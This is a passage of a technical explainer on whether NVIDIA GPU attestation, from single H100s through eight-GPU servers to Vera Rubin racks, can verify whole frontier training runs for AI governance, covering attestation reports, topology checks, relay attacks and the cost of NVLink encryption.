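# Extending GPU attestation from one chip to a whole frontier training run

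## What attesting one GPU proves, and what a training run would need proved

Attestation lets someone remotely check what a computer chip is and what firmware it runs. The chip signs a short statement with a key its maker built in, and the checker compares that statement with values the maker has published. The usual beneficiaries are cloud customers. For example, a hospital that rents a server to process patient records can check, before it sends any data, that the server contains the hardware it is paying for and that the hardware will keep the cloud company's staff out.

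Attestation also has a use in AI governance. Governments may come to supervise or limit the training of the most capable models, and two rival governments that agree on such rules will each want to know that the other is keeping them. A developer that could attest its training run could support its claims about the run with evidence. The party that operates the computers and makes a claim about them is the prover, and the party that checks the claim is the verifier. They might be a company and its regulator, or two states that barely trust each other.

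The best-known demonstrations for AI governance each used one accelerator or none, while a frontier training run uses many thousands of them for months. How far a verifier can extend these demonstrations to a full training run depends on what attesting a single chip proves, which is fairly narrow.

### How one GPU attests itself

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account for NVIDIA's chips. NVIDIA publishes overviews but keeps most of the relevant firmware closed, so the researchers, at IBM and Ohio State University, worked out how the system operates by instrumenting the open parts of the driver, intercepting its exchanges with the chip, and comparing what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They examined only one of the eight H100s in their test machine because the machine's confidential mode did not yet support several GPUs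 at once.

The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the first with a confidential computing mode. In that mode, the GPU isolates its memory and encrypts traffic between itself and the processor. This requires a processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The GPU attaches to a virtual machine running inside the TEE, called a confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues measured how much the mode hides from the host by reading every address in the 16-megabyte window through which a host normally inspects the GPU's control registers. About 8% of the reads returned values with the mode off, while 99.78% returned zero with it on. The host could still read 1,042 fields, and NVIDIA has published no specification of what they do.

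Attestation begins in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses on each GPU. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and as far as Gu and colleagues could establish, only a small security processor inside the GPU can use it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key. The fused key and the boot code fixed in the silicon are together the root of trust, meaning that trust in anything the GPU later signs depends on them.

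When the GPU powers on, it goes through secure boot. Each stage of firmware checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage before handing over control, and firmware without a valid signature does not run. On some boards, a separate microcontroller checks the earliest firmware before the GPU's own boot code checks it again. The hardware then prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset, according to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

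A valid signature shows that NVIDIA released the firmware at some point, but not which release the chip is running, and an old release may have a known vulnerability. The GPU therefore also measures its firmware by computing hashes, short fingerprints that change if the input changes at all. It combines some of these measurements with the fused secret to derive an attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key. It then signs a certificate for the attestation key with the fused key.

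In the arrangement that Gu and colleagues traced, the verifier is a program inside the confidential virtual machine. It first assembles a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key up to NVIDIA. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. A tampered driver could supply a false topmost certificate, so the verifier replaces that one with its own stored copy. It also queries an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

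Then it sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and accepts only a report bound to that number. Without this step, a prover could record a good report, change the firmware and then replay the recording. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes this check for the processor's report, and the GPU's report carries a nonce in the same way.

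The GPU returns a device report signed with the attestation key. On the H100, the report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the driver and firmware versions, which the verifier uses to fetch the reference values, NVIDIA's signed lists of approved measurements for each version. The verifier compares the 64 records with these values, and any mismatch means the check fails. If everything matches, the user of the virtual machine can switch the GPU to its ready state. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU will run programs written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, only after this switch. NVIDIA also offers the comparison as a remote service for customers who would rather not run their own verifier.

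Every check in this sequence relies on NVIDIA, which fused the key, issued the certificates, approved the firmware and runs the revocation service. A hospital can accept having to trust NVIDIA more easily than a rival state can.

### What the device report leaves out

A passing report shows that a genuine H100, with approved firmware and in confidential mode, answered the verifier's challenge a moment ago, but it doesn't show what the H100 will run next.

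The 64 records cover firmware and settings. The training program reaches the GPU later, from the virtual machine, and the data arrives after that. Neither appears in the report. The records also don't count arithmetic operations, so an H100 that has trained a model for two months would return the same measurements as one that has sat idle since it booted. GPUs have performance counters, which developers use to see how hard a program is working the chip, but Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode disables them because a spy could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. A development mode leaves the counters on. A verifier who wants to measure work therefore wants something that the designers deliberately turned off to protect ordinary customers.

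The processor can fill part of the gap. A confidential virtual machine produces its own signed report, which can include hashes of the operating system and the application. Trask and colleagues describe how each layer measures the next as it loads, so that the chain covers the whole stack. But a hash doesn't identify the software unless somebody the verifier trusts can rebuild that software from source and get the same hash. Otherwise, the verifier learns only that the machine is running some fixed program, not which one. Training data needs similar treatment. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses Intel TDX and H100 hardware, defines attestable properties of training and inference, and tracks a large dataset with a hash that the system can update piece by piece.

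A deeper difficulty is that confidential computing is designed against a different adversary. It protects an honest tenant from a possibly dishonest cloud operator. The tenant's virtual machine is trusted and has full power to configure the GPU, and Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who compromises it has in effect undone the GPU's protection as well. In a training run, the prover is very often both operator and tenant, since it owns the data center and wrote the software inside the virtual machine. The verifier therefore can't assume that software is trustworthy, and has to establish what it is and that it would not misreport the work. The prover also has physical possession of the chips for years, whereas NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the memory.

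The device report is still useful because it lets the verifier identify the chip and check its condition. Any stronger claim about what the chip did depends on both.

### What people have demonstrated so far

The governance pilots have mostly used TEEs to evaluate finished models, which is easier than using them for training. An outside evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret, because questions that leak into training data spoil the test, and the developer wants to protect its model's weights. If both check what software runs in an attested TEE before loading their secrets into it, the only thing they need to reveal to each other is the score.

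OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used stand-ins for anything sensitive, with the old public model GPT-2 replacing an Anthropic model and five rows of a public biology dataset replacing the institute's questions. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Most of that time was spent on people approving things, while the transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The partners left clusters of GPU enclaves to future work and warned that, with many GPUs, the timing of messages between them could leak information.

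A pilot with real secrets followed two years later. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that it had let outsiders test a Gemini Flash Lite model in this way, using OpenMined's software and unreleased questions from the benchmark consortium MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. For verification, the pilot's three concessions are more interesting than its success. Google's model ran on some proprietary code that the evaluators could not inspect. Google publishes the source of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot rebuild it and get an identical hash, because the build takes private signing keys as input. And Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. *Double Blind Evals* reports all three, and AVERI, the evaluation institute that took part, accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all the code. A treaty inspector, however,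 could hardly agree to let the prover carry out part of the verification.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at Cambridge ran safety benchmarks inside an Amazon enclave with no GPU, and published a signed statement that tied the model, the test code and the test data to the result. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 for an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. Running the model on a CPU instead of a GPU multiplies the cost by 21.7, and the enclave then roughly doubles it. The researchers expect that confidential GPUs could bring the overhead down to about five times, but said these GPUs were limited by a lack of multi-GPU support. NVIDIA's white paper, dated two months later, describes modes that put eight GPUs into one confidential virtual machine.

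Only AICert, by the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security, concerned training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents it as a proof of concept for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model. AICert relies on a virtual trusted platform module, a security component supplied by the cloud provider that accumulates hashes in a set of registers. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert starts a fresh machine and records a hash of its boot software in the registers. It adds a hash of the inputs, runs the fine-tuning, adds a hash of the resulting weights, and has the cloud provider sign all of these hashes. Anyone can then check that the weights came from that code and data.

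That links a model to its training, which none of the evaluation pilots attempted. The link has two weaknesses for a verifier. First, the default machine in Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) uses an A100, a GPU from the generation before Hopper with no confidential mode, so the evidence covers the software around the GPU and the verifier has to trust the GPU itself. Second, Aguirre and Millet list the amount of compute among the properties that the certificate binds, but the registers in the overview hold hashes of software, inputs and outputs, with no count of operations. Development had not gone much further by August 2025, when RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* still advised against using AICert in production.

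| Demonstration | Protected hardware | Accelerators | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP processor with H100, on Azure | 1 | GPT-2 (at most 1.5 billion parameters) | Evaluation |
| AICert, 2024 | Azure virtual machine with virtual trusted platform module | 1 (A100, itself unattested) | TinyLlama (1.1 billion), as the worked example | Fine-tuning |
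| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | AWS Nitro Enclave, four processor cores | 0 | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits | Evaluation |
| Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026 | Intel TDX processor with H100, on Google Cloud | 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (size undisclosed) | Evaluation |

### What a training cluster looks like

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example of a training run at the relevant scale because Meta published its figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which developers of leading models rarely do. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,384 H100s, and the training compute was about 3.8×10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). This is no longer a large run. In 2024 xAI was already assembling a cluster of about 100,000 H100s, six times as many, and the largest clusters of late 2026 are larger still and use newer chips.

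An H100 server usually holds eight GPUs, so 16,384 of them fill 2,048 servers. Inside a server, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect, through four switch chips called NVSwitches. Between servers, data travels through network cards and switches over either InfiniBand, a network standard from supercomputing, or Ethernet, which Meta used for this run. Both support remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets the network cards move data from one server's memory to another's without the processor copying it. An H100 can send about 450 gigabytes a second over NVLink, compared with about 50 through the 400-gigabit network connection that Meta gave each GPU.

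That difference shapes how engineers divide the work, since no single GPU can hold a model of this size, let alone train it in reasonable time. They combine several methods:

- **Tensor parallelism** splits individual matrix multiplications among GPUs. The GPUs must exchange partial results several times in every layer of the model, so engineers usually keep this inside one server, on NVLink.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of GPUs a consecutive block of layers. A group passes its results on to the next block, and corrections flow back the other way.
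- **Data parallelism** runs many copies of the model on different portions of the data. After each step the copies add up their gradients, the proposed adjustments to the weights, so that all of them stay identical.
- **Expert parallelism** applies to models in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised sub-networks. Different GPUs hold different sub-networks, and tokens travel to whichever GPU holds the right one.

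Llama 3.1 405B has no such sub-networks and did not use the last of these. For most of its training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta split each matrix multiplication 8 ways and the layers into 16 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs, or 16 servers, and Meta ran 128 copies. Summing gradients across the copies is a collective operation, an exchange in which many GPUs combine or share data. A run performs such operations continuously for weeks.

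With one GPU, the verifier can at least say that the chip computed whatever came out of it. In a cluster, each GPU works mostly on numbers it received from other GPUs, and the finished weights are a joint product of all of them. Each device report describes a single chip and contains nothing about the GPUs it exchanges data with. The 16,384 reports would therefore not change if a 129th copy of the model, on hardware that never answered a challenge, added its gradients to the sum at every step. Nor would they change if half of the attested GPUs spent the two months on some other model.

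The volume of data is a lesser worry. One round of attestation for the whole run would produce 16,384 device reports, containing a little over a million hashes in total, plus a report from every confidential virtual machine. A computer can easily compare a million hashes, but there is no way yet to bind the reports to each other and to the job. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists attestation across disaggregated machines as an open question because a method for one machine does not automatically extend to a workload that many machines share.

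### Six claims inside "we attested the run"

A prover who says that it has attested a training run could be making any of several claims, some much harder to establish than others. In the table below, each claim can fail even if all the claims above it are true.

| Claim | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|
| The chips are genuine | Software with a stolen key poses as a GPU |
| The chips are in the right state | A genuine GPU runs outdated firmware, or has confidential mode switched off |
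| The attested chips are the ones working together | The prover collects valid reports from idle GPUs while other machines do the training |
| The chips ran the declared program | The right GPUs train on twice the declared amount of data |
| The chips did nothing else | The same GPUs also train a second, secret model |
| No other chips contributed | Another cluster does the first month of training, and the prover loads its weights at the start |

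The device report is direct evidence of a chip's genuineness and state, and the prover can cover 16,384 H100s by repeating the procedure for one. Repetition doesn't help with the third claim or those after it. To show that the attested chips are the ones working together, the prover needs evidence about their connections. To show what the chips ran, it needs evidence about software and data, like the evidence AICert produced for one small machine. To show that they did nothing else, it has to account for all of their time, which no demonstration in the table of pilots tried to do.

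*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper most of whose authors are at the research organisation RAND, starts from what states would have to verify about AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It divides the task into four subgoals. The first two concern declared uses of computing power. Subgoal 1A is to verify that models and their outputs were produced as claimed, and 1B is to verify that the declared models, data and code have the required properties, for instance that a model got the score its developer reports on a safety test. The other two concern undeclared uses. Subgoal 2A is to account for all use of the data centres that the verifier knows about, and 2B is to establish that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used to break the rules.

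The claim about the declared program corresponds to subgoal 1A. The claims about genuineness, state and working together have no subgoal of their own, because they matter only to a verifier who relies on evidence from the chips. That verifier needs all three before it can believe anything about 1A, while one who used, say, interviews with staff could skip them. "Did nothing else" corresponds to 2A. "No other chips contributed" falls under both 2A and 2B, since the extra chips might be in a declared data centre or in one the verifier has never heard of. A rule that takes effect above some total of training compute depends on all of the last three claims, because unreported work in any of those places lowers the declared total.

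Both OpenMined pilots and *Attestable Audits* address 1B, which is about testing a model once it exists. Only AICert addresses 1A, and it does so on one GPU. None of the four addresses 2A or 2B. The pilots set out to solve a different problem and largely solved it, but the fact that TEEs have been tried for AI governance supports a much smaller conclusion than it seems to.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could verify compliance by itself if fully implemented: security features on the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that record quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Attestation belongs to the first layer, so their proposal does not rely on it alone. They judge that this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but that a determined state could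 probably get around it today. One of the unsolved problems they list for it matches the fourth claim almost exactly. The problem is how a verifier that can already trust the system software would work out which program is running, and where the model and the data are, if the prover is trying to obscure them.

The sixth claim faces a different kind of obstacle. Attestation works by challenge and response, and a verifier can only challenge chips it knows about. A hidden cluster returns no report, so attestation cannot distinguish it from a cluster that does not exist.

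## Attesting all the chips in one server or rack

A single server is the easiest place to check whether the attested chips are the ones working together. In a run like Llama 3.1 405B, tensor parallelism requires a server's eight GPUs to constantly exchange data. Customers can already attest such a server as a unit, using a procedure NVIDIA publishes.

### The procedure for an eight-GPU Hopper server

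NVIDIA's original confidential mode on Hopper allows only one GPU per confidential virtual machine and doesn't let GPUs exchange data directly, so it can't be used to train a large model. NVIDIA therefore added a mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts the PCIe connection between the processor and the GPUs. In this mode, one confidential virtual machine gets all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches, and the GPUs exchange data over NVLink unencrypted because encryption would slow this generation down. According to NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, a server can't mix the two modes.

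A verification tool inside the virtual machine does the checking. NVIDIA's *Architecture* divides its work into 16 steps, which amount to these:

1. The tool counts the GPUs and the switches.
2. It checks that each one is configured for confidential computing.
3. It collects a device report from every GPU and passes the reports to a verifier, which can be a program on the machine or NVIDIA's remote service. The verifier checks each report much as it would for a single GPU.
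4. If the GPUs pass, the tool does the same for the switches, which sign reports of their own.
5. It applies a policy, a set of rules about which claims must hold for each device.
6. It checks the topology, meaning which devices are connected to which.
7. It puts the GPUs into the ready state, in which they accept work, and shows the user the results.

In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool generates one nonce for the eight GPU reports and another for the four switch reports. A verifier outside the machine would have to choose these nonces itself, since a nonce picked by the prover's own software doesn't show that the reports are new. Users can't change the policy that comes with the tool. That suits a cloud customer, but a regulator might want to reject a firmware version that NVIDIA still approves, and would then have to apply its own rules to the reports.

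The ready state is also weak evidence that a GPU passed attestation. NVIDIA (2025) explains in its August release notes that the driver blocks work until either the attestation software or the user marks the GPU as ready. This stops a customer from using an unchecked GPU by accident, but a prover who controls the virtual machine can mark the GPU as ready by hand, whether or not it passed.

The same release notes describe a problem for long runs. While the virtual machine is running, Protected PCIe can't replace the keys that encrypt traffic between the processor and the GPUs. Each key works with a limited number of counter values, and when they run out, transfers fail and the application crashes. NVIDIA's remedy is to restart the virtual machine. This creates new sessions with the GPUs, and the verifier has to attest the server again.

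Nearly everything known about this procedure comes from NVIDIA, since Gu and colleagues could study only one GPU at a time.

### Why the topology check is needed

Each of the 12 reports describes one device. If two of the eight GPUs that answered were in a different building, and two unchallenged GPUs occupied their slots in the server under inspection, all 12 reports could still have valid signatures and approved measurements. The topology check is meant to establish that these eight GPUs are connected to these four switches.

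NVIDIA's guide doesn't explain how the tool makes the comparison, but the switches can supply suitable evidence. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists the facts that a verifier can extract from a switch's report, including the switch's identifier and a list of identifiers for its connections to GPUs. With four such lists, a verifier could check that they all show the same GPUs and that no ninth GPU is attached. But both fields are optional, and version 2.0 of the claims, an older version, omits them. A remote verifier who receives only that version would have to trust the tool's result for the topology or go back to the raw evidence. Since the tool runs inside the prover's virtual machine, the verifier would first have to establish that the prover hasn't altered it before trusting its result.

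The check is more important in Protected PCIe mode. NVIDIA normally treats NVLink and the switches as untrusted, so data must be encrypted before it leaves a GPU, but this mode trusts them. A device that didn't belong on the NVLink fabric might be able to read or change the weights and gradients passing over it, which is why the switches need to attest.

The topology check covers only the fabric. Neither the GPU reports nor the switch reports cover a server's network cards. A hidden extra copy of the model would most likely send its gradients in through those cards, so every server in the run could still pass the check.

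### Tying the GPUs to the processor

The GPUs depend on the processor's TEE. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across many machines, calls the processor the trust anchor and includes the GPU evidence in one combined report for each machine. The combined report proves little unless the verifier knows that the processor and the GPUs belong to the same machine and are taking part in the same session.

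The session begins before attestation, when the NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware carry out a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Each side sends the other a value derived from its own secret. Both can then compute the same encryption key, but someone watching the connection can't. The driver and the GPU use this key to encrypt all their later messages. Another GPU can't take over the session because it doesn't have the key.

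The processor's report adds evidence about the software that communicates with the GPU. If the report's hashes cover the driver, the verifier can check that this driver only communicates with a GPU over a proper session.

One signature can also cover both kinds of evidence. The processor's report has a field that software can fill before the processor signs it. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) uses this field for NVIDIA's attestation output and details of the machine, so swapping in different GPU reports later would invalidate the processor's signature.

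But that signature proves only that software in the virtual machine had the GPU reports when the processor signed. The software could have received them from another machine. Intel Trust Authority checks processor and GPU evidence together, but its client collects the two separately, and the GPU's server can be local or remote (Intel, 2026). A combined verdict therefore doesn't by itself show that the processor and GPU are in the same machine. That conclusion depends on the driver and the program that gathered the reports, and the prover will usually have chosen both.

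NVIDIA's engineers regard this kind of binding as unfinished. In the abstract of a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed binding separate components into trusted subsystems, to prevent relay and substitution attacks, among the problems they had encountered. In a relay attack, a genuine device somewhere else answers the challenge meant for the device under inspection. In a substitution attack, a different device replaces the one that passed. A nonce prevents neither, because it shows only that an answer is recent, not where it came from. The general remedy is to tie each device's signed answer to the connection the device uses, so that the answer is not valid on any other connection. The session keys partly do this between one processor and one GPU, but doing it for dozens of processors, GPUs and switches is harder. The engineers also complained of inconsistent implementations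 and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

Processors also have a relay problem, because a confidential virtual machine's report identifies the code it runs but not the machine it runs on. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose combining that report with evidence from a trusted platform module so that both must come from the same physical chassis. They prove in a formal model that their design prevents relays even if the host's software is malicious. However, one of the design's two roots of trust is the infrastructure provider. That works for the customer of a reputable cloud company, but a prover that owns the data centre would be vouching for itself.

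### From Hopper servers to Vera Rubin racks

On Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA's confidential computing covers at most eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Only the Vera Rubin rack is meant to cover more, and its documentation lags well behind the announcements.

| Generation | Devices to attest | Who verifies | Is the mode shipping? (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper server (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs, 4 NVSwitches and the processor's confidential virtual machine | NVIDIA's remote service or a local verifier for the GPUs and switches; a separate check, such as Intel's, for the processor | Yes |
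| Blackwell server (B200, B300) | Up to 8 GPUs and the processor's confidential virtual machine | NVIDIA's remote service or a local verifier for the GPUs; a separate check for the processor | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the NVLink fabric | No worked example in NVIDIA's attestation guide | The hardware is; the release notes don't list the rack-scale mode |

The main change on Blackwell is that the GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic. The switches can't read the data they carry, so a verifier has less need to know what firmware the switches run. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the evidence for such a system as the Intel processor's report and NVIDIA's GPU attestation.

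Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper described eight Blackwell GPUs in one virtual machine, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month listed support for only one GPU. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers, a packaged way of running AI software in TEEs, now list multi-GPU support for the B200, and version 1.1.0 adds the B300. All the GPUs in a server must still go to a single virtual machine.

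NVIDIA describes the much larger Vera Rubin NVL72 as a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors with confidential computing across the whole rack. If each GPU and processor produced one device report, those chips alone would produce 108. The rack contains many separate computers, so one confidential virtual machine can't simply take over all of it as it does in an eight-GPU server. Nertney and Gilson's abstract refers to a "multi-node solution" but gives no details.

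NVIDIA designs the Vera processor too, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that the company says the processor's confidential computing feature makes the rack-scale environment possible. In the eight-GPU servers described above, the processor comes from Intel or AMD, so a verifier has signatures from two companies. In a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA makes the processors, the GPUs and the NVLink switches. That should make it easier to combine the evidence, but a state that worries about NVIDIA's independence from the US government would have no second chipmaker to rely on.

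Some of the evidence needed to attest a rack already exists for an earlier one, the Blackwell-generation GB200. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* covers the switch tray, which holds the rack's NVLink switches. Security chips on the tray sign measurements of the firmware for its two switch chips, management controller, programmable logic and processor. A trusted platform module covers the software that starts the tray's operating system. The management controller collects the security chips' measurements and passes them to the remote verifier. It makes up a nonce if the verifier doesn't provide one, so a careful verifier always provides one. The verifier has to get the trusted platform module's evidence another way, because it isn't available through the controller.

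For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists attestation in the NVLink 6 switch chip itself, with NVIDIA again supplying the reference values. A verifier could use all of this to check what firmware the switches run, but would need a topology check for the whole rack to establish which 72 GPUs they connect.

NVIDIA announced in 2026 that Vera Rubin was in full production, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* includes Rubin among the GPUs that its confidential computing protects. It is much less clear that a customer can attest a complete rack. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running these workloads, wrote in May that the protection covers Hopper and Blackwell "today, and Rubin in the future". Version 1.1.0 of the container release notes, apparently the newest NVIDIA had published by December 2026, lists no Rubin system,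 no GB200 or GB300 rack, and no mode that spans several servers. The contents of NVIDIA's attestation guide, as shown in *CPP SDK Examples*, include examples only for Hopper and Blackwell.

Someone planning an attested run from the public documentation should assume that the largest unit available is the eight-GPU server. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would then consist of 2,048 separately attested servers, with nothing yet to link them to each other. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names 11 cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, but they could be using it on older hardware or with one GPU at a time, so the article doesn't show that larger units can be attested. NVIDIA may also have given its largest customers tools that it hasn't documented publicly.

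### Checking reports in batches

NVIDIA's remote service could originally check only one GPU at a time. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the company began testing batch attestation of GPUs and switches in August 2024 and made it a stable feature that October. The service returns an overall verdict for the batch and a separate set of claims for each device, in the order the user submitted the reports. The overall result contains a hash of each device's claims, so a verifier can confirm that the claims belong to that verdict.

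Intel Trust Authority accepts up to eight GPUs in one request and can check the processor along with them. Intel checks its own processor's evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, then puts both results into one signed token. Attesting 16,384 GPUs once would take 2,048 requests, one per server. That is a modest load if attestation happens only at startup, which is when it normally takes place, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

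A run that relied on Intel's service would also need NVIDIA's to be available. If NVIDIA's service fails to respond, Intel issues no token, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. Intel also offers a local verifier, which compares the GPU measurements without sending them to NVIDIA. It still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, so it protects the verifier from some outages, but the verifier must still trust NVIDIA.

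Intel recommends that a customer's policy mainly check the overall verdict, a single true or false for all the GPUs in a request. For a training run, a verifier also needs to count the GPUs. If it sends out 2,048 challenges and receives 2,048 passing verdicts, one server could have answered all of them, with a fresh nonce each time. The verifier therefore has to read the unique identifier in each device's claims and make sure that none appears twice.

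The claims for each device also give its model, its driver and firmware versions, and whether its debugging features are switched off. A verifier can use these to apply a stricter rule than NVIDIA's, such as requiring the same firmware on every GPU in the run. A verdict of "false" for eight GPUs could mean that a single chip has an expired certificate. The claims show which chip failed and which check it failed, so the operator can fix or replace it and keep using the other seven.

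Google and AMD also provide parts of this system. Google Cloud's confidential computing API can accept GPU and switch evidence from an eight-GPU Hopper server, and Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes an open tool that lets customers check an NVIDIA GPU from inside their virtual machine. AMD supplies processors whose TEEs can host the virtual machine. These arrangements are all for attesting NVIDIA accelerators. Attesting a run on Google's TPUs or AMD's GPUs would need device keys and reference values from the chips' maker, along with evidence of how the chips are connected. A run that mixed accelerators would need a verifier that can check every kind.

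## Encrypting traffic between GPUs and what it costs training

Even when all eight GPUs in a server pass attestation, someone with access to the circuit board might be able to read or change the data passing between the GPUs, and their attestation reports would look the same. A verifier that trusts the chips but not the links between them therefore can't be sure of the result.

Protected links can also help to show that the attested chips are the ones working together. If two GPUs share a secret key that no other device has, each can check whether a message came from the other, and an unattested GPU couldn't add its own gradients to the sum. To convince a verifier, the prover's software must never have access to the keys, since the prover could then pass them to other GPUs.

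### What authenticated encryption adds

NVIDIA's confidential computing uses AES-GCM, a standard form of authenticated encryption. The sender encrypts each message with a secret key and a number that changes every time. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that without this number, the same data would always produce the same encrypted output, and an eavesdropper could learn something from the repetitions.

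An attacker who can't read encrypted data could still alter it, and the receiving GPU would then decrypt the wrong numbers and train on them. To prevent this, the sender also uses the key to compute a short tag from the encrypted message. The receiver recomputes the tag, and if the two differ, decryption fails with an error.

An attacker could still record a valid message with its tag and send it again later. To detect this, both ends count the messages, and the receiver decrypts with its own count instead of one supplied by the sender. By the time a repeated message arrives, the receiver's count has increased, so the tag no longer matches.

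A cloud customer mostly wants the secrecy, but a verifier has more use for the tags and the counts. The prover usually knows its own weights already, and the verifier is worried that something outside the attested group is contributing to the run. The tags and counts can't show whether the numbers being sent are correct, because an attested GPU that runs the wrong program will send wrong gradients with valid tags.

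### Why Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted

Protected PCIe, Hopper's eight-GPU mode, leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed, as NVIDIA acknowledged when it announced the mode's general release in 2025. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attacker could therefore compromise the data. The reply said yes, and explained that the design explicitly traded security for performance to meet customer demand. It also gave reasons why such an attack might be difficult in practice. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain an analyser that can decode it. The attacker would probably also have to modify the circuit board to insert the analyser, which might slow the link or corrupt data enough for the system's user to notice.

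These obstacles matter much less when the prover owns the servers. A state could afford to develop an analyser, and it can modify its own boards whenever it likes. There is no chance of detection, because the user who might notice the disturbance is the prover. Still, the prover could bring in outside gradients more easily through the network cards, so unencrypted NVLink is unlikely to be the weakest point of a Hopper run.

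Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt and decrypt NVLink traffic at close to the link's full speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* A user later confirmed in the thread that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured 510 gigabytes a second between two B300s inside a confidential virtual machine, but they didn't repeat the test with encryption off.

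They also point out that a tenant has no way to attest the host software that controls how the NVSwitches route traffic, or the routes it sets. Encryption makes this gap less serious because a bad route can then stop data from arriving but can't expose it or alter it unnoticed.

VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin rack encrypts traffic across its whole NVLink fabric of 72 GPUs, and NVIDIA advertises performance close to that without encryption. The training measurements described below all come from servers with eight GPUs or fewer.

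### Where encryption enters a ring all-reduce

How much encryption slows training depends on how the GPUs exchange data. In an all-reduce, a common collective operation, every GPU starts with its own array of numbers, such as a gradient, and ends with the sum of all the arrays. One standard method arranges the GPUs in a ring, with each sending data only to the next.

Suppose there are N GPUs, each with a gradient of S bytes:

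1. Each GPU cuts its gradient into N equal pieces of S/N bytes.
2. Each GPU sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that piece and passes the partial sum on at the next step. After N−1 steps, every GPU holds the finished sum of one piece.
3. The GPUs pass the finished pieces around the ring. After another N−1 steps, every GPU has all N of them.

The operation takes 2(N−1) steps. Each GPU sends S/N bytes per step, or 2(N−1)/N × S bytes in total. With eight GPUs, each sends 1.75 times the size of the gradient over 14 steps. With 128 GPUs, each sends 1.98 times the size of the gradient over 254 steps. As more GPUs are added, the amount of data each one sends levels off just below 2S, while the number of steps keeps growing.

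With encrypted links, each GPU has to encrypt and tag the piece it sends at every step, and check and decrypt the piece it receives. In the first phase, it has to decrypt each piece before it can add its own numbers. In the second phase it does no arithmetic, but it still has to decrypt each piece and re-encrypt it for the next GPU, because each pair of neighbours has its own key. An all-reduce across N GPUs therefore requires 2(N−1) encryptions and 2(N−1) decryptions on each GPU, or 28 operations per GPU when N is eight.

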